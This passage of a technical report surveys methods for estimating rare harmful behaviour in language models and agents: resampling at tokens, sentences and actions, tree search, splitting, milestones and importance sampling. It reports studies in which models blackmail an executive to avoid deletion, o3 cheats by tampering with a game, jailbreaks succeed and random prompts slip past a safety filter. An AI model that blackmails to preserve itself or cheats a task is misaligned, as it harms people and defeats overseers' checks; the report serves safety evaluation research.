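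The 5% cut-off is reasonable for common outcomes but risky for rare ones. If harm begins with a token that has a 1% probability, this method never samples continuations from that token.

Some of the fluctuation in such plots is sampling noise. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on 100 multiple-choice questions with two 8-billion-parameter models, using 200 continuations per point instead of the earlier study's 30. The curves became smooth except for sharp changes at a few forks. Since neighbouring states usually have similar outcomes, the researchers could pool their continuations. With branch points at every fourth token, 30 continuations per point with pooling were about as accurate as 100 without it.

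Pooling helps least near the forks, where a safety team needs it most. The error there rose from 0.07 with a branch point at every fourth token to 0.16 with one at every sixteenth, where the method missed the fork altogether. At the largest forks, the pooled estimates were slightly worse than the raw counts. The 90% intervals from the pooled data contained the observed value only 48% to 64% of the time. Evaluators trying to detect a sudden turn towards harm are better off with raw counts at closely spaced points.

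### Restarting text at every sentence

Restarting a run at each sentence takes less compute than restarting at each token, and sentences are easier to interpret. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied a 14-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on ten mathematics problems that the model solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. The study took one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem and sampled 100 continuations from every sentence. An average solution had 144 sentences, so it required about 14,000 continuations.

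The researchers measured a sentence's effect by comparing the final answers when it was present with those when the model wrote something else in its place. Often the model just rephrased the sentence, which reveals nothing about its effect, so they kept only continuations that began with a sentence of different meaning. By this measure, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt changed the answer most, and calculations changed it less.

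A method that takes less compute is to interrupt the model and make it answer immediately. When Bogdan's team tried this, calculations appeared to matter most. The two methods give different results because an interrupted model has not yet taken steps that it would reliably have taken later. An evaluator who stopped the office agent halfway and asked whether it was going to send the salary file would face the same problem, because the reply might differ from what the agent would have done if left alone.

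### Which sentences led to blackmail

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to blackmail. In the scenario, adapted from work at Anthropic, an AI system called Alex manages a company's email. Alex reads that the company will delete it at 5 p.m., and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers tested four reasoning models: two Qwen models, a DeepSeek-R1 model and a Llama model modified by Nvidia. For each model, they took 20 runs that had ended in blackmail and sampled 100 continuations from every sentence of the reasoning. GPT-4.1-mini judged the results.

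If researchers remove a sentence from a model's output, the model may express the same idea a few lines later. Macar's team therefore kept resampling until the idea did not return, and used the number of attempts to measure how persistent the idea was. They then compared outcomes with the sentence present to outcomes from continuations in which the idea never returned.

Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the easiest to remove, taking about one to four attempts, but removing them made almost no difference to the outcome. The researchers measured the effect as a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.001 to 0.003, where zero means that two sets of outcomes have the same distribution. If there were only two outcomes and blackmail occurred about half the time, that would be a change of roughly two to four percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan,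 such as a proposal to email the executive and threaten exposure, had a larger effect.

The most alarming sentence in a transcript may therefore not mark a rise in risk. A monitor that searched for talk of survival would flag text that barely affects what the model does next. The result covers only one scenario, and only runs that ended in blackmail, so it cannot show how often the models blackmail.

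In a separate experiment, Macar's team had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job candidates. They generated 500 runs for each version of a résumé and restarted each run only once from every sentence. They then grouped similar sentences across all the runs and calculated each group's average effect on the decision. Remarks that the candidate was overqualified, for instance, made rejection more likely. This design covers many more runs and can show which kinds of step tend to raise risk, but it cannot measure the branch risk of any one state.

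### Text the model would not have written

Evaluators often want to edit a transcript before restarting it, to see what would have happened if the model had paused or thought of the consequences. Macar's team tested whether such edits give reliable answers. They inserted sentences at influential points in the reasoning, for example to express doubt, raise an ethical concern or suggest an alternative. Some sentences were off-policy, meaning that the researchers wrote them or copied them from other models or from the same model's other runs. For the on-policy sentences, the researchers resampled the model at that exact point until it produced a sentence with the intended meaning.

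The effects of the handwritten, off-policy sentences clustered near zero. The on-policy sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail or, in a second scenario, whistleblowing. In the blackmail scenario, the model continued as if the sentence were not there after about 25% of the handwritten sentences and 11% of the on-policy ones. It visibly changed its plan after 65% of the handwritten sentences and 67% of the on-policy ones.

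Part of the resampled sentences' advantage may come from their content. The handwritten sentences were generic, such as "But wait, is this really the right approach?", whereas a resampled sentence can refer to the plan the model is considering. The experiment does not separate the effect of content from the effect of being on-policy. Either way, if an evaluator inserts a stock sentence of doubt and the blackmail rate stays the same, this does not show that doubt makes no difference.

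Longer passages of inserted text can have the opposite effect. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an experiment that combined the prompt from one decision with the opening of the reasoning from another, in which the agent had chosen a different action. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave the action matching the borrowed reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the action matching the prompt only 0.13 to 0.17. Even the first tenth of the reasoning was enough to make the model favor the action that matched it.

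Macar's team gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected reasoning that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint, added increasingly long portions of the reasoning to the same question, and sampled 100 continuations at each length. Across 40 questions, the share of continuations that reached the wrong answer usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence.

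When evaluators insert text that the model did not write, a sentence may have too little effect, and a passage may largely determine the rest of the run. They therefore cannot assume that an edited transcript errs on the safe side.

### Restarting an agent between actions

Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh (2026), in *Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking in Closed Frontier Models*, used whole actions as branch points because they were studying closed models. They had OpenAI's o3 play a form of tic-tac-toe against a strong opponent. o3 could give up points for a hint or cheat by tampering with the game. The researchers restarted two runs in which o3 had cheated and two in which it had asked for a hint, 20 times before and after each action.

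In the runs that ended in cheating, the model had tried early on to read the opponent's source code and received only an error message. It learned nothing useful from this, yet it was more likely to cheat afterwards than if it had made that choice again from scratch. In one of the other runs, o3 went straight to a practice game, and the share of continuations that chose the hint over cheating rose from about 0.5 to 0.8. With 20 continuations, each share has a standard error of about 0.1, so a single comparison is weak evidence, but the pattern was the same in all four runs. GPT-5 did not show this pattern.

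The failed attempt did no damage, and a pass/fail test would not count it, but branching showed that the risk of cheating rose at that point. Because GPT-5 behaved differently, evaluators would have to measure the change in risk separately for each model before treating such an attempt as a warning sign.

### Searching for harm instead of sampling it

Randomly sampled continuations mostly show what a model usually does. For rare harms, Lin and colleagues argue that safety should be "measured by search, not sampling". Their program, BOA, searches the tree of possible runs and concentrates on branches that look dangerous.

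The 2025 version of BOA handled single responses. It tested whether a model could produce any harmful response to a given prompt with a probability above a certain floor. It first drew ten ordinary samples. If none was harmful, it extended partial responses token by token, using a judge's scores to choose where to continue. With up to ten minutes per prompt, it found a harmful response from Llama 3.1 8B for 24% of the 128 prompts, compared with 12% for ordinary sampling that processed the same number of tokens. For Gemma 3, the difference was smaller, at 34% compared with 32%.

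A search that found nothing was often inconclusive. For Llama 3.1 8B, BOA found harm on 24% of the prompts, ran out of time on 70%, and checked every response above the floor without finding harm on only the remaining 6%.

Lin and colleagues published a version of BOA for agents in 2026, which handles much longer texts. One turn can run to hundreds of tokens, and a judge could not score every token in the time available, so BOA extends the text in chunks of four tokens. Within a turn, the chunks form a tree in which each branch is a different continuation. BOA first explores a variety of openings, then goes deeper into those that seem most likely to end in harm. When a turn ends in a tool call, the environment carries it out, and the result starts a new tree for the next turn. The turns themselves form a larger tree, which BOA explores level by level.

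To limit the search, BOA ignores runs that are too unlikely. A fixed cut-off would not work, because the probability of any exact text shrinks as the text gets longer. Lin's team instead uses a likelihood budget. A run of n tokens must have a probability of at least

τ(n) = ε × (average probability of the first n tokens of a run),

where the user chooses ε. In the 2025 experiments, ε was usually one in 10,000. The safety score is then defined as

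S = (total probability of the safe runs above the floor) / (total probability of all runs above the floor).

A score of 1 means that every run above the floor is safe.

Lin's team tested four models on 72 prompts from an agent-safety benchmark, with a limit of 600 seconds per prompt. They chose the prompts from three groups: those where all four models had looked safe in ordinary temperature-0 runs, those where none had, and those where only some had. The quotas they describe add up to 48 prompts, not 72, so it is unclear how many came from each group. Across all prompts, Qwen2.5 32B had a mean score of 0.53 and Llama 3.1 70B had 0.52. On the prompts where only some models had looked safe, Qwen2.5 32B scored 0.55 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.18.

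The cost varied widely between models:

| Model | Tokens per prompt | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92,900 | 358 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 6,700 | 122 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 12,800 | 139 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,100 | 190 |

### Can search replace sampling?

BOA's harmful runs are real evidence that a model can do harm, but it is much harder to interpret the score as a probability.

One reason is that the reported score does not match the definition. For the experiments, Lin and colleagues describe the score as the fraction of explored runs that the judge labelled safe. Suppose an agent is safe 99% of the time, and the search examines ten safe runs and ten harmful ones. The score should be close to 0.99 by the definition, but it is 0.50 as a fraction of explored runs. A search that finds harm more effectively would therefore lower the score, even if the agent stayed the same. However,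 the algorithm described in the paper weights branches by probability, so it is unclear how much this problem affects the published scores.

The likelihood floor can cause an error in the opposite direction, because it applies to exact texts. An agent might give one particular refusal half the time and do harm 1% of the time, but word the harmful action in a million equally likely ways. Each harmful text then has a probability of one in 100 million. The average in the formula is at least 0.25, because half of all runs produce a text with probability 0.5. With ε at one in 10,000, the floor is about one in 40,000. Every harmful text falls below it, so the agent gets a perfect score despite doing harm in 1% of runs. Ordinary sampling would probably detect this failure within a few hundred runs.

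The searches were also small. BOA evaluates each point in the tree by running five continuations of 100 tokens. It used 1,100 tokens per prompt for Llama 3.1 70B, which would cover about two points if the continuations ran to full length. That model's score of 0.88 on the prompts where every model had looked safe therefore comes from very little exploration.

Tool calls with errors count as safe because they never reach the environment. Some of them resemble blocked attempts, except that the model's own bad formatting prevented the harm. Lin's team acknowledges that this could inflate weaker models' scores, but points out that Llama 3.1 8B made many such errors and still scored lowest. The rule also complicates comparisons between versions of one model, because a new version that differs only in formatting its calls correctly will score lower.

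BOA treats the environment as deterministic, which is nearly true of a file system. But if the AI is using a website or emailing a colleague, part of the risk depends on how the website or colleague responds, and BOA's score omits that part.

A search could yield a sound lower limit on the failure rate. BOA computes the probability of each run it finds, and two different runs cannot both happen, so in a deterministic environment adding the probabilities of the distinct harmful runs gives the limit. It would usually be very low. If a model gives each token of a 100-token text a probability of 0.9, the whole text has a probability of about one in 38,000, and a thousand such texts would establish a lower limit of only 2.7%.

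Search is more useful for finding states worth examining. Once BOA has found a harmful run, evaluators can restore an earlier state of that run, sample ordinary continuations from it and estimate its branch risk without the bias of the search. To turn this into a failure rate, they would also need to know how often ordinary runs reach that state, and they can't learn this by sampling fresh runs if only one in a million does.

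## Breaking a rare failure into a series of likelier steps

Even if only one run in a million reaches a dangerous state, evaluators can estimate that rate by dividing the path to it into stages, estimating the probability of reaching each stage from the one before, and multiplying the results. Physicists developed this technique, known as splitting, to calculate how many particles get through a thick radiation shield. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, trace it to a 1951 paper by Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris.

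A program that simulates particles one at a time wastes most of its work, because the shield absorbs almost all of them near the surface. With splitting, the physicist divides the shield into layers. Whenever a simulated particle enters a new layer, the program replaces it with several copies, and each copy continues along its own random path. The program records what share of the particles crosses each layer, and multiplying these shares gives the probability that a particle gets through the whole shield. Branching resampling does the same with an AI agent, whose copies also diverge by chance.

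Engineers who calculate the risk that a building will collapse can't rely on copies to diverge, because the same ground motion always has the same effect on a simulated building. In 2001, Siu-Kui Au and James Beck published subset simulation, a version for such cases in which the program makes small random changes to the copies.

Both versions need a score, which is a number that rises as a sample gets closer to failure. For a particle it could be the depth it has reached, and for a building the distance the top floor sways. The procedure is then:

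1. Draw a set of samples and calculate their scores.
2. Set a level that a fixed share of them passes, often the top tenth.
3. Discard the rest and copy the survivors until the set is back to its original size.
4. Vary the copies, either by letting a random process run on or by changing the inputs slightly.
5. Repeat with a higher level until the samples reach the failure itself.
6. Multiply the shares that passed.

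The program rejects any change to an input that takes the score below the level. It also accepts changes towards unlikely inputs less often than changes towards likely ones, so that the samples above the level keep the proportions they would have under ordinary sampling.

### Four levels of one in ten

Suppose the program keeps 1,000 samples at a time, and a tenth of them pass each of four levels, the last of which is the failure. A sample can reach a level only by passing those below it, so

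P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 given level 1) × P(level 3 given level 2) × P(failure given level 3) = 0.1⁴ = 1/10,000.

The program starts with 1,000 samples. It keeps the 100 survivors from each level, so each of the three later levels needs only 900 new samples, for a total of 3,700. An ordinary test with 3,700 samples would most likely contain no failures.

The squares of the relative errors approximately add, as they did for the two-stage estimate of the office agent's leaks. Each level contributes 0.9/(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.009, so the four levels add up to 0.036, and the relative error of the final estimate is √0.036, or about 19%. Ordinary sampling would need about 280,000 samples to do as well. The 19% figure assumes that the copies are independent, but in practice they resemble the survivors they came from. If the 1,000 samples at each later level are equivalent to only a third as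 many independent ones, the relative error rises to 30%, which ordinary sampling would match with about 110,000 samples.

The rarer the failure, the more samples subset simulation saves. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates that ordinary sampling needs 100/p samples for a relative error of 10%, where p is the probability of the failure. For a failure with a probability of one in 100,000, that is ten million samples. Subset simulation with 20,000 samples per level would need about 100,000.

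### What a poor score does

The ideal score would be branch risk, because each level would then keep the states from which failure is most likely. But branch risk is what the evaluators are trying to measure, so they need a substitute.

Suppose the office agent's score is again the number of restricted files it has opened. In one run in ten, the agent opens many restricted files to answer a question but never emails anyone. All the leaks come from the one in 1,000 runs in which it attaches a folder without opening anything in it. A tenth of those runs leak the salaries, so the true failure rate is one in 10,000. The first level keeps the runs with many opened files and discards the dangerous ones. Every later copy descends from a harmless run, so the estimate ends up at or near zero. The evaluators would probably get the same answer if they repeated the procedure, so agreement between repetitions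 does not show that the score is good.

A poor choice of score and levels can also make the estimate too high. Wang and colleagues tested a program that recognises handwritten digits by adding random disturbances to images and counting how often its answer changed. With a million disturbances per image, the average probability of a changed answer was 0.403%. Conventional subset simulation gave 0.96%, 2.4 times too high. The paper attributes this to thresholds so loose that the method counted harmless samples as failures. Scores derived from examples of failures gave estimates between 0.402% and 0.403%, using about one and a half times as many samples.

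Sudden failures, in which a single token commits the model to harm, have no useful score, so splitting gains nothing over ordinary sampling.

### Random prompts and random outputs

Suppose a model's reported failure probability is one in 10,000. If the prompt is random and the model answers a given prompt the same way every time, one prompt in 10,000 always triggers the failure. If the prompt is fixed and the output is random, everyone who sends that prompt has a one in 10,000 chance of seeing the failure. A developer could remove the first kind of failure by blocking the prompts that cause it, but this would work for the second kind only if users could do without the prompt. Only the second number is an elicitation probability, which makes it a branch risk at the start of a run.

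Most of the 2026 work on language models makes the prompt random. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) draws prompts from eight distributions, including ones based on computer code and Spanish text, and estimates how often a chosen token would be the model's most likely next token. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses a program called RareTrap to turn random numbers into 40-token prompts. It estimates how often the response would run past a length limit, usually 20,000 tokens, or become almost entirely repetitive. The open-weight models in that study always output the most likely token, so only the prompt is random. The two commercial models use the provider's sampling settings, so their results average over prompts and outputs.

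Wang and colleagues also studied jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to do what it was trained to refuse. For these, each random draw was a whole conversation in which one model rewrote a request for up to 20 turns, trying to make another model comply.

Dorman and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and let the output vary. They studied how often an eight-million-parameter model trained on children's stories produced text that was very hard to read, or text that had an extremely high or low probability under the model. They measured difficulty with a standard readability index and used the logarithm of the text's probability as the second score.

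The table compares the three studies that used splitting.

| Study | Models | Score | Lowest probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parulekar and Liu | Three small models with one to four layers | The chosen token's lead over its closest rival | About one in a billion | About 40 million calculations with the model's last layer |
| Eshra and colleagues | Ten open-weight models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | Length or repetitiveness of the response | About one in 4,300 | 200 to 3,700 responses |
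| Wang and colleagues, jailbreaks | Llama 3.1 8B | Position of the response in a judge model's internal representation | About one in 20,000, after scaling | Accuracy levelled off at about 50,000 samples |

Parulekar and Liu's settings determine how much computation their method needs. They kept 2,000 samples and tried 900 changes to each one between levels. They let 40% of the samples pass each level, so estimating a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 levels.

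### How accurate the estimates were

Parulekar and Liu compared their estimates with a brute-force count from 4.3 billion random prompts. The standard deviation of the errors across tokens ranged from 0.7 to 3.1 powers of ten, depending on the model and type of prompt. The estimates were often wrong by a factor of five, and in the worst settings by a factor of 1,000 or more. Three of the settings included tokens that the researchers had picked because an earlier estimate was far too low, which may exaggerate the upper end of that range. The brute-force count is also uncertain for the rarest tokens, since a probability of one in a billion produces only about four hits, but this error is much smaller.

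Repeated estimates for the same token typically differed by no more than about 25%, so the error came from the method rather than chance. To avoid searching through texts, the method varies the numbers inside the model just before the output, using a distribution fitted to the values that ordinary prompts produce. If that distribution is wrong in its tails, the estimate will be wrong too. Some of the values the method reaches may not correspond to any possible prompt.

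When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, the researchers' method was on average more accurate than its main rival for two of the three models and about as accurate for the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the rival method scored better because it usually overestimated. Evaluators who most want to avoid missing a danger might therefore prefer the rival method.

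Eshra and colleagues' results show the multiplication at work. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the program set its levels at 492, 1,022 and 2,243 tokens, each of which a tenth of the samples passed. From the last of these, 23.3% went on to at least 6,000 tokens:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 = 0.000233.

With the same 3,700 responses, ordinary sampling would be expected to find about one such case. The researchers compared RareTrap with ordinary sampling in four configurations. They ran RareTrap five times in each, and its average fell within the 95% interval in all four. But ordinary sampling still worked in these configurations, and the paper limits its accuracy claims to that range.

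The prompts affected the results as much as the models did. RareTrap builds its prompts from the vocabulary of a second model, and the choice of that model changed some estimates by almost a factor of 100. For Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B, the probability of an overlong response was 54.5% with prompts built from its own vocabulary and 0.93% with prompts built from that of a small Qwen model. Neither figure is an estimate of how often users would see such a response, since people don't write prompts like these. With Claude, a safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts but only about 30% at the fourth level, so part of the progress through the levels came from finding prompts that got past the filter.

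The jailbreak estimates have the smallest reported errors but are the weakest evidence. The attacks weren't rare failures, since they succeeded 5% to 25% of the time. Wang and colleagues got rare failure rates by assuming that as few as one user in 1,000 is an attacker and multiplying by that share. Their best score gave an average error of 2.6%, compared with 56.6% for a score they had carried over from the image experiment, but the rates they compared against were uncertain by about 28%.

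Their method also needs examples of the failure. It estimates how often a response gets a high score and then corrects for high-scoring responses that are harmless and jailbreaks that score low:

P(jailbreak) = P(high score) × (share of high scores that are jailbreaks) / (share of jailbreaks that score high).

If all these quantities come from the same labelled conversations, the formula returns the jailbreak rate in those conversations by definition, so close agreement would show little. On a different type of attack, the old correction gave an error of about 42%. New labels reduced the error to 2.9%, but evaluators who have never seen a failure have no such labels.

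Dorman and colleagues did not use levels. Their program cuts a story at a random point, lets the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result with a probability that depends on the score. Each step restarts from an intermediate state. The program does this with several strengths of preference for unusual scores, then reweights the samples to undo the preference, which is a form of importance sampling. The model is small enough for the team to generate millions of ordinary stories as well, but even that many mostly show its typical behaviour.

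All these scores are easy to calculate for any response. An agent's progress towards a harmful action is harder to put into one number, and evaluators of agents have used subtasks instead.

### Milestones

In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the milestone method for estimating whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, such as setting up a copy of itself on a new server. Evaluators divide the task into subtasks that the agent must complete in order. They start the agent at the beginning of each subtask, as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiply the success rates to estimate its chance of completing the whole task. The same arithmetic applies to a harmful action.

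Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the method on ten harmless tasks, such as debugging a program or following clues through a series of folders. They used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, with 100 complete runs per task and 100 attempts at each milestone. Each attempt at a later milestone continued a randomly chosen run that had passed the previous one, as in splitting.

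The method worked well when the researchers counted a complete run as successful only if it passed every milestone in order. The true success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval for only one task. But when they counted every run that ended with the right answer, the true rate was above the interval for seven of the ten tasks. In the folder task, the agent succeeded in 79% of complete runs, while the milestone estimate was 39%. In a task about quantities of freon, the figures were 91% and 56%. The evidence is weaker for some of the seven. In one, the agent succeeded in 76% of 100 runs and the upper end of the interval was 75.3%, a gap well within sampling error.

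The bias arises mainly because agents reached the right answer without passing the milestones in the prescribed order, while the method multiplies the probabilities along that one route and leaves out all the others. Højmark's team deliberately chose tasks in which each step depended on the last, so the bias is likely to be worse in open-ended work. This is dangerous when estimating harm, because the estimate will be too low if the stages miss leaks that take another route, as the office agent's folder checkpoint did.

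Phuong's team had a second method, expert best-of-N, for tasks on which the agent never passed a milestone. The agent proposes several next steps, and software sorts them by the probability the model gave them. A human expert then picks the first one that would make progress. If the expert picks step number i on the list, the estimate is multiplied by 1/(i(i + 1)), so it halves even when the expert picks the model's top choice. Højmark's team tested the method on a task in which GPT-3.5 had to double a number repeatedly over eight steps. GPT-3.5 succeeded in 96% of complete runs, but the expert method estimated 0.4%, because it halved the estimate at each of the eight steps. Across the ten tasks, the estimates had little relation to the true rates and were always too low.

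### Two runs at the same milestone

Even if every run follows the prescribed route, two runs at the same milestone can have very different chances of completing the next stage. One agent may have written clean code that is easy to extend, and another may have passed the same test with code that will soon break. As with branch risk, the correct factor for the next stage is the probability of completing it, averaged over the states in which agents actually arrive, and the probability from a single prepared state can be far from that average.

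On the one task that Højmark's team misjudged under the strict count, the estimate depended heavily on the solution used to start the second stage. The agent had to modify a program, run it and modify it again. Only seven of 100 attempts passed the first milestone, all with poor solutions, and continuing from those gave an estimated overall success rate of 0.1%. Starting the second stage from a solution written by a person raised the estimate to 4.3%. The rate in complete runs was 1%, based on a single success in 100.

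The errors can be much larger if one hidden condition affects every stage. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example with two milestones, extended here to four. Suppose the agent settles on an approach that gets it past every milestone in one run in ten, and passes none in all other runs. Evaluators who make fresh attempts from four prepared states see a success rate of one in ten at each. They multiply these rates and get one in 10,000, as in the worked case above, but the true rate is one in ten.

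Splitting gives the right answer here because it copies the survivors. After the first level, every survivor has the successful approach and passes the other three levels, so the estimate is 0.1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1. But the copies must include whatever let the survivors pass. If the agent's approach exists only in hidden reasoning that the evaluators can't restore, the copies lose it and the error returns.

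### What a record of failures can show

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also worked out what evaluators can conclude when an agent fails every attempt at every milestone. They applied this to one of Phuong's tests, in which two Gemini 1.0 models each made ten attempts at each of four milestones and never succeeded. If all four milestones have the same success probability, the calculation behind the rule of three gives it an upper limit of 8.8% at 97.5% confidence. For passing all four in a row, the limit is

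0.088⁴ ≈ 0.00006,

or about one in 16,600 for the whole task. Unequal probabilities would not raise this limit.

Nearly all of this reassurance comes from multiplying the milestone success rates together. If a single hidden condition decided all four milestones, the same 40 failures would show only that the success rate is below 8.8%, which is no more than 40 failed attempts at the complete task would show.

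The conclusion also depends on how much progress an agent keeps after a failed attempt. The researchers calculated how many attempts at individual milestones the agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. The limit was 185 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only ten if it keeps all its progress. A real agent that has rented a server or opened an account would usually still have it after the next step fails, so the lower figure may be more relevant to deployment.

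These results do not solve the problem that agents at the same milestone can have different chances of going further. They assume that an agent in deployment is never more likely to pass a milestone than it was from the prepared state, whatever has happened to it before. The paper calls this the transport assumption and does not test it.

Evaluators can test part of it. They can continue each surviving run several times. If some survivors succeed far more often than others, a single prepared state is a poor substitute for them. Evaluators can also compare the product of the stage probabilities with the success rate in complete runs, counting success by any route, as Højmark's team did. That comparison requires tasks on which complete runs sometimes succeed, so for a harm too rare to appear in complete runs, evaluators can't check how much of the risk lies outside the stages they chose.

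## Measuring a rare failure through a less safe version of the model

Splitting works only if evaluators can find stages that lead up to the harm. If they can't, a version of the model with less safety training may help. Developers often have such versions, and behaviour that is rare in the released model may be common in one of them. Evaluators can sample from the less safe version, collect many failures, and calculate how often the released model would have produced the same outputs.

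### Reweighting the outputs

Importance sampling does this by giving each output a weight. If the original model produces output x with probability P(x), and the less safe version produces it with probability Q(x), the weight is

w(x) = P(x)/Q(x).

Evaluators get both probabilities by multiplying the token probabilities that each model reports. They draw n outputs from the less safe version and estimate the original's failure rate as

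p ≈ (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) × h(xᵢ),

where h(xᵢ) is 1 if the judge labels output i harmful and 0 otherwise. The estimate is right on average if the less safe version can produce every harmful output that the original can.

Suppose the office agent leaks the salary file in one run in 10,000, while a less safe version leaks it in one run in five. If every kind of leak is 2,000 times as likely in the less safe version, each leak has a weight of 0.0005. In 1,000 runs the evaluators see about 200 leaks and estimate

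200 × 0.0005 / 1,000 = 0.0001.

The relative error is about 6%. Ordinary sampling would need 2.5 million runs to do as well.

The calculation goes wrong if the two versions leak in different ways. Suppose half of the original's leaks come from attaching the folder and half from pasting the salaries into an email. The less safe version still attaches the folder in one run in five, but it pastes the salaries in only one run in a million. An attached folder then has a weight of 0.00025, and a pasted salary list has a weight of 50. In 999 out of 1,000 such tests, no run contains a pasted list, and the evaluators estimate about half the true rate. In the remaining test, a single pasted list adds 50/1,000 and raises the estimate to 5%, which is 500 times the true rate. The estimates average out to the true rate over all tests, but no single test comes close to it. As with a poor score in splitting,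 most tests would agree with each other, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. They split the error into two parts:

(relative error)² = (1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

Here r is the share of the less safe version's outputs that are harmful. D is the variance of the weights among those harmful outputs, divided by the square of their mean. In the first example, r is 0.2 and D is zero. In the second, r is still 0.2 but D is about 50,000, so the typical error is about 16 times the true rate. With 1,000 ordinary runs, the typical error would be about three times the true rate. A less safe version can therefore make the estimate worse, even if it fails often.

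### Why long outputs are difficult

The weight of a whole output is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences between the models build up. Suppose the original chooses between two words with equal probability at every step, while the less safe version picks the first word 60% of the time. Each token then multiplies the weight by either 0.83 (0.5/0.6) or 1.25 (0.5/0.4). After many tokens, a few outputs have very large weights and most have weights near zero.

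The effective sample size measures how much precision is lost to uneven weights. It is the number of equally weighted outputs that would give about the same precision, which is roughly the number of sampled outputs divided by the average squared weight. In this example, the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.042 per token, so 1,000 outputs have an effective sample size of about 665 with 10 tokens and about 17 with 100 tokens. With 300 tokens, evaluators would need about 200,000 outputs to reach an effective sample size of one.

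### From single tokens to harmful answers

The first systematic work on language models, by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton in 2024, dealt with single tokens rather than long outputs. They posed the problem that Parulekar and Liu later took up, in which the prompt comes from a precisely defined distribution and nothing else is random. Wu and Hilton's importance sampling therefore changed the prompts, favouring those that made the chosen token more likely, and needed no second model.

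The earlier study compared two importance sampling methods for choosing such prompts. One treated each position in the prompt separately, and the other changed tokens step by step so that neighbouring tokens still fitted together. The study also tried fitting a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolating into its tail, a method the later study used as a baseline. Importance sampling did best, but extrapolation also beat ordinary sampling.

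In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to complete answers. They fixed the prompt and estimated its elicitation probability. They tested five models, ranging from 1 billion to about 14 billion parameters, on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks.

One answer per prompt is not enough to measure rare failures with ordinary sampling. At temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the prompts and Phi-4 to 1.0%. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per prompt at temperature 1, the judge found at least one harmful answer for 74% of the prompts with Llama 3.1 8B and 27% with Phi-4. Llama 3.1 8B also looked safer than Qwen2.5 7B with few samples, but less safe after 1,000.

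Some of these harmful answers may be judge errors. If the judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 safe answers as harmful, 63% of perfectly safe prompts would have at least one flagged answer.

The team made a less safe version of the model by altering its internal activations as it ran. Three settings controlled the result: the strength of the change, the share of the original model's probabilities mixed in at each token, and the point at which the original took over. The last two help keep the weights stable. After the original takes over, the probabilities of each token under the sampling process and the original model are the same, so their ratio is 1 and only the earlier tokens affect the weight.

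Taking over partway is a form of branching resampling from off-policy openings, and the weights correct for how rarely the original would write them.

The researchers chose the settings using a tenth of the prompts. They sampled answers under many random combinations of settings, then chose the combination that gave the harmful answers the highest probability, counting each answer in proportion to its weight. An answer that the original model would almost never give therefore had little influence on the choice. They used this combination for all of a model's prompts.

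### How well the harmful-answer estimates held up

With 1,000 samples per prompt, most of the estimates agreed with counts from 10,000 ordinary samples. Angell's team reports that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and that 500 were enough for probabilities around one in 10,000. The team also tested the method on flattery and made-up facts, using two models with 20 leading questions for each. It was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and the gains were largest where the behaviour was rarest.

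The check works only down to a probability of one in 10,000, because that is the smallest nonzero rate that 10,000 samples can give. Even at that rate the check is weak, since a single harmful answer in 10,000 samples is compatible with a true probability anywhere from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800.

Angell and colleagues also left out every prompt whose ordinary count was zero. If importance sampling had given one of those prompts a probability of 1%, the estimate would have been clearly wrong, but the comparison would not have included it. Leaving out these prompts also favours those that happened to produce a harmful answer, so the ordinary counts for the rarest remaining cases will tend to be too high.

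Some of the published estimates are far too low for the team to check. For one request, the estimate for Phi-4 was five in a trillion. The team then had another model, Grok 3, reword each request in 25 ways without trying to get around the safeguards. For this request, the worst rewording had an estimated probability of 0.15%, which is 300 million times as high.

The exact ratio means little, but fresh samples confirmed that wording matters. For each of 100 requests, the team sampled 100 ordinary answers to the original wording and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimate. Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the rewordings, so the estimates had identified more dangerous prompts. However, the elicitation probability for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for the next user's wording, and forecasts across many prompts must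 account for that variation.

### Training a model to fail

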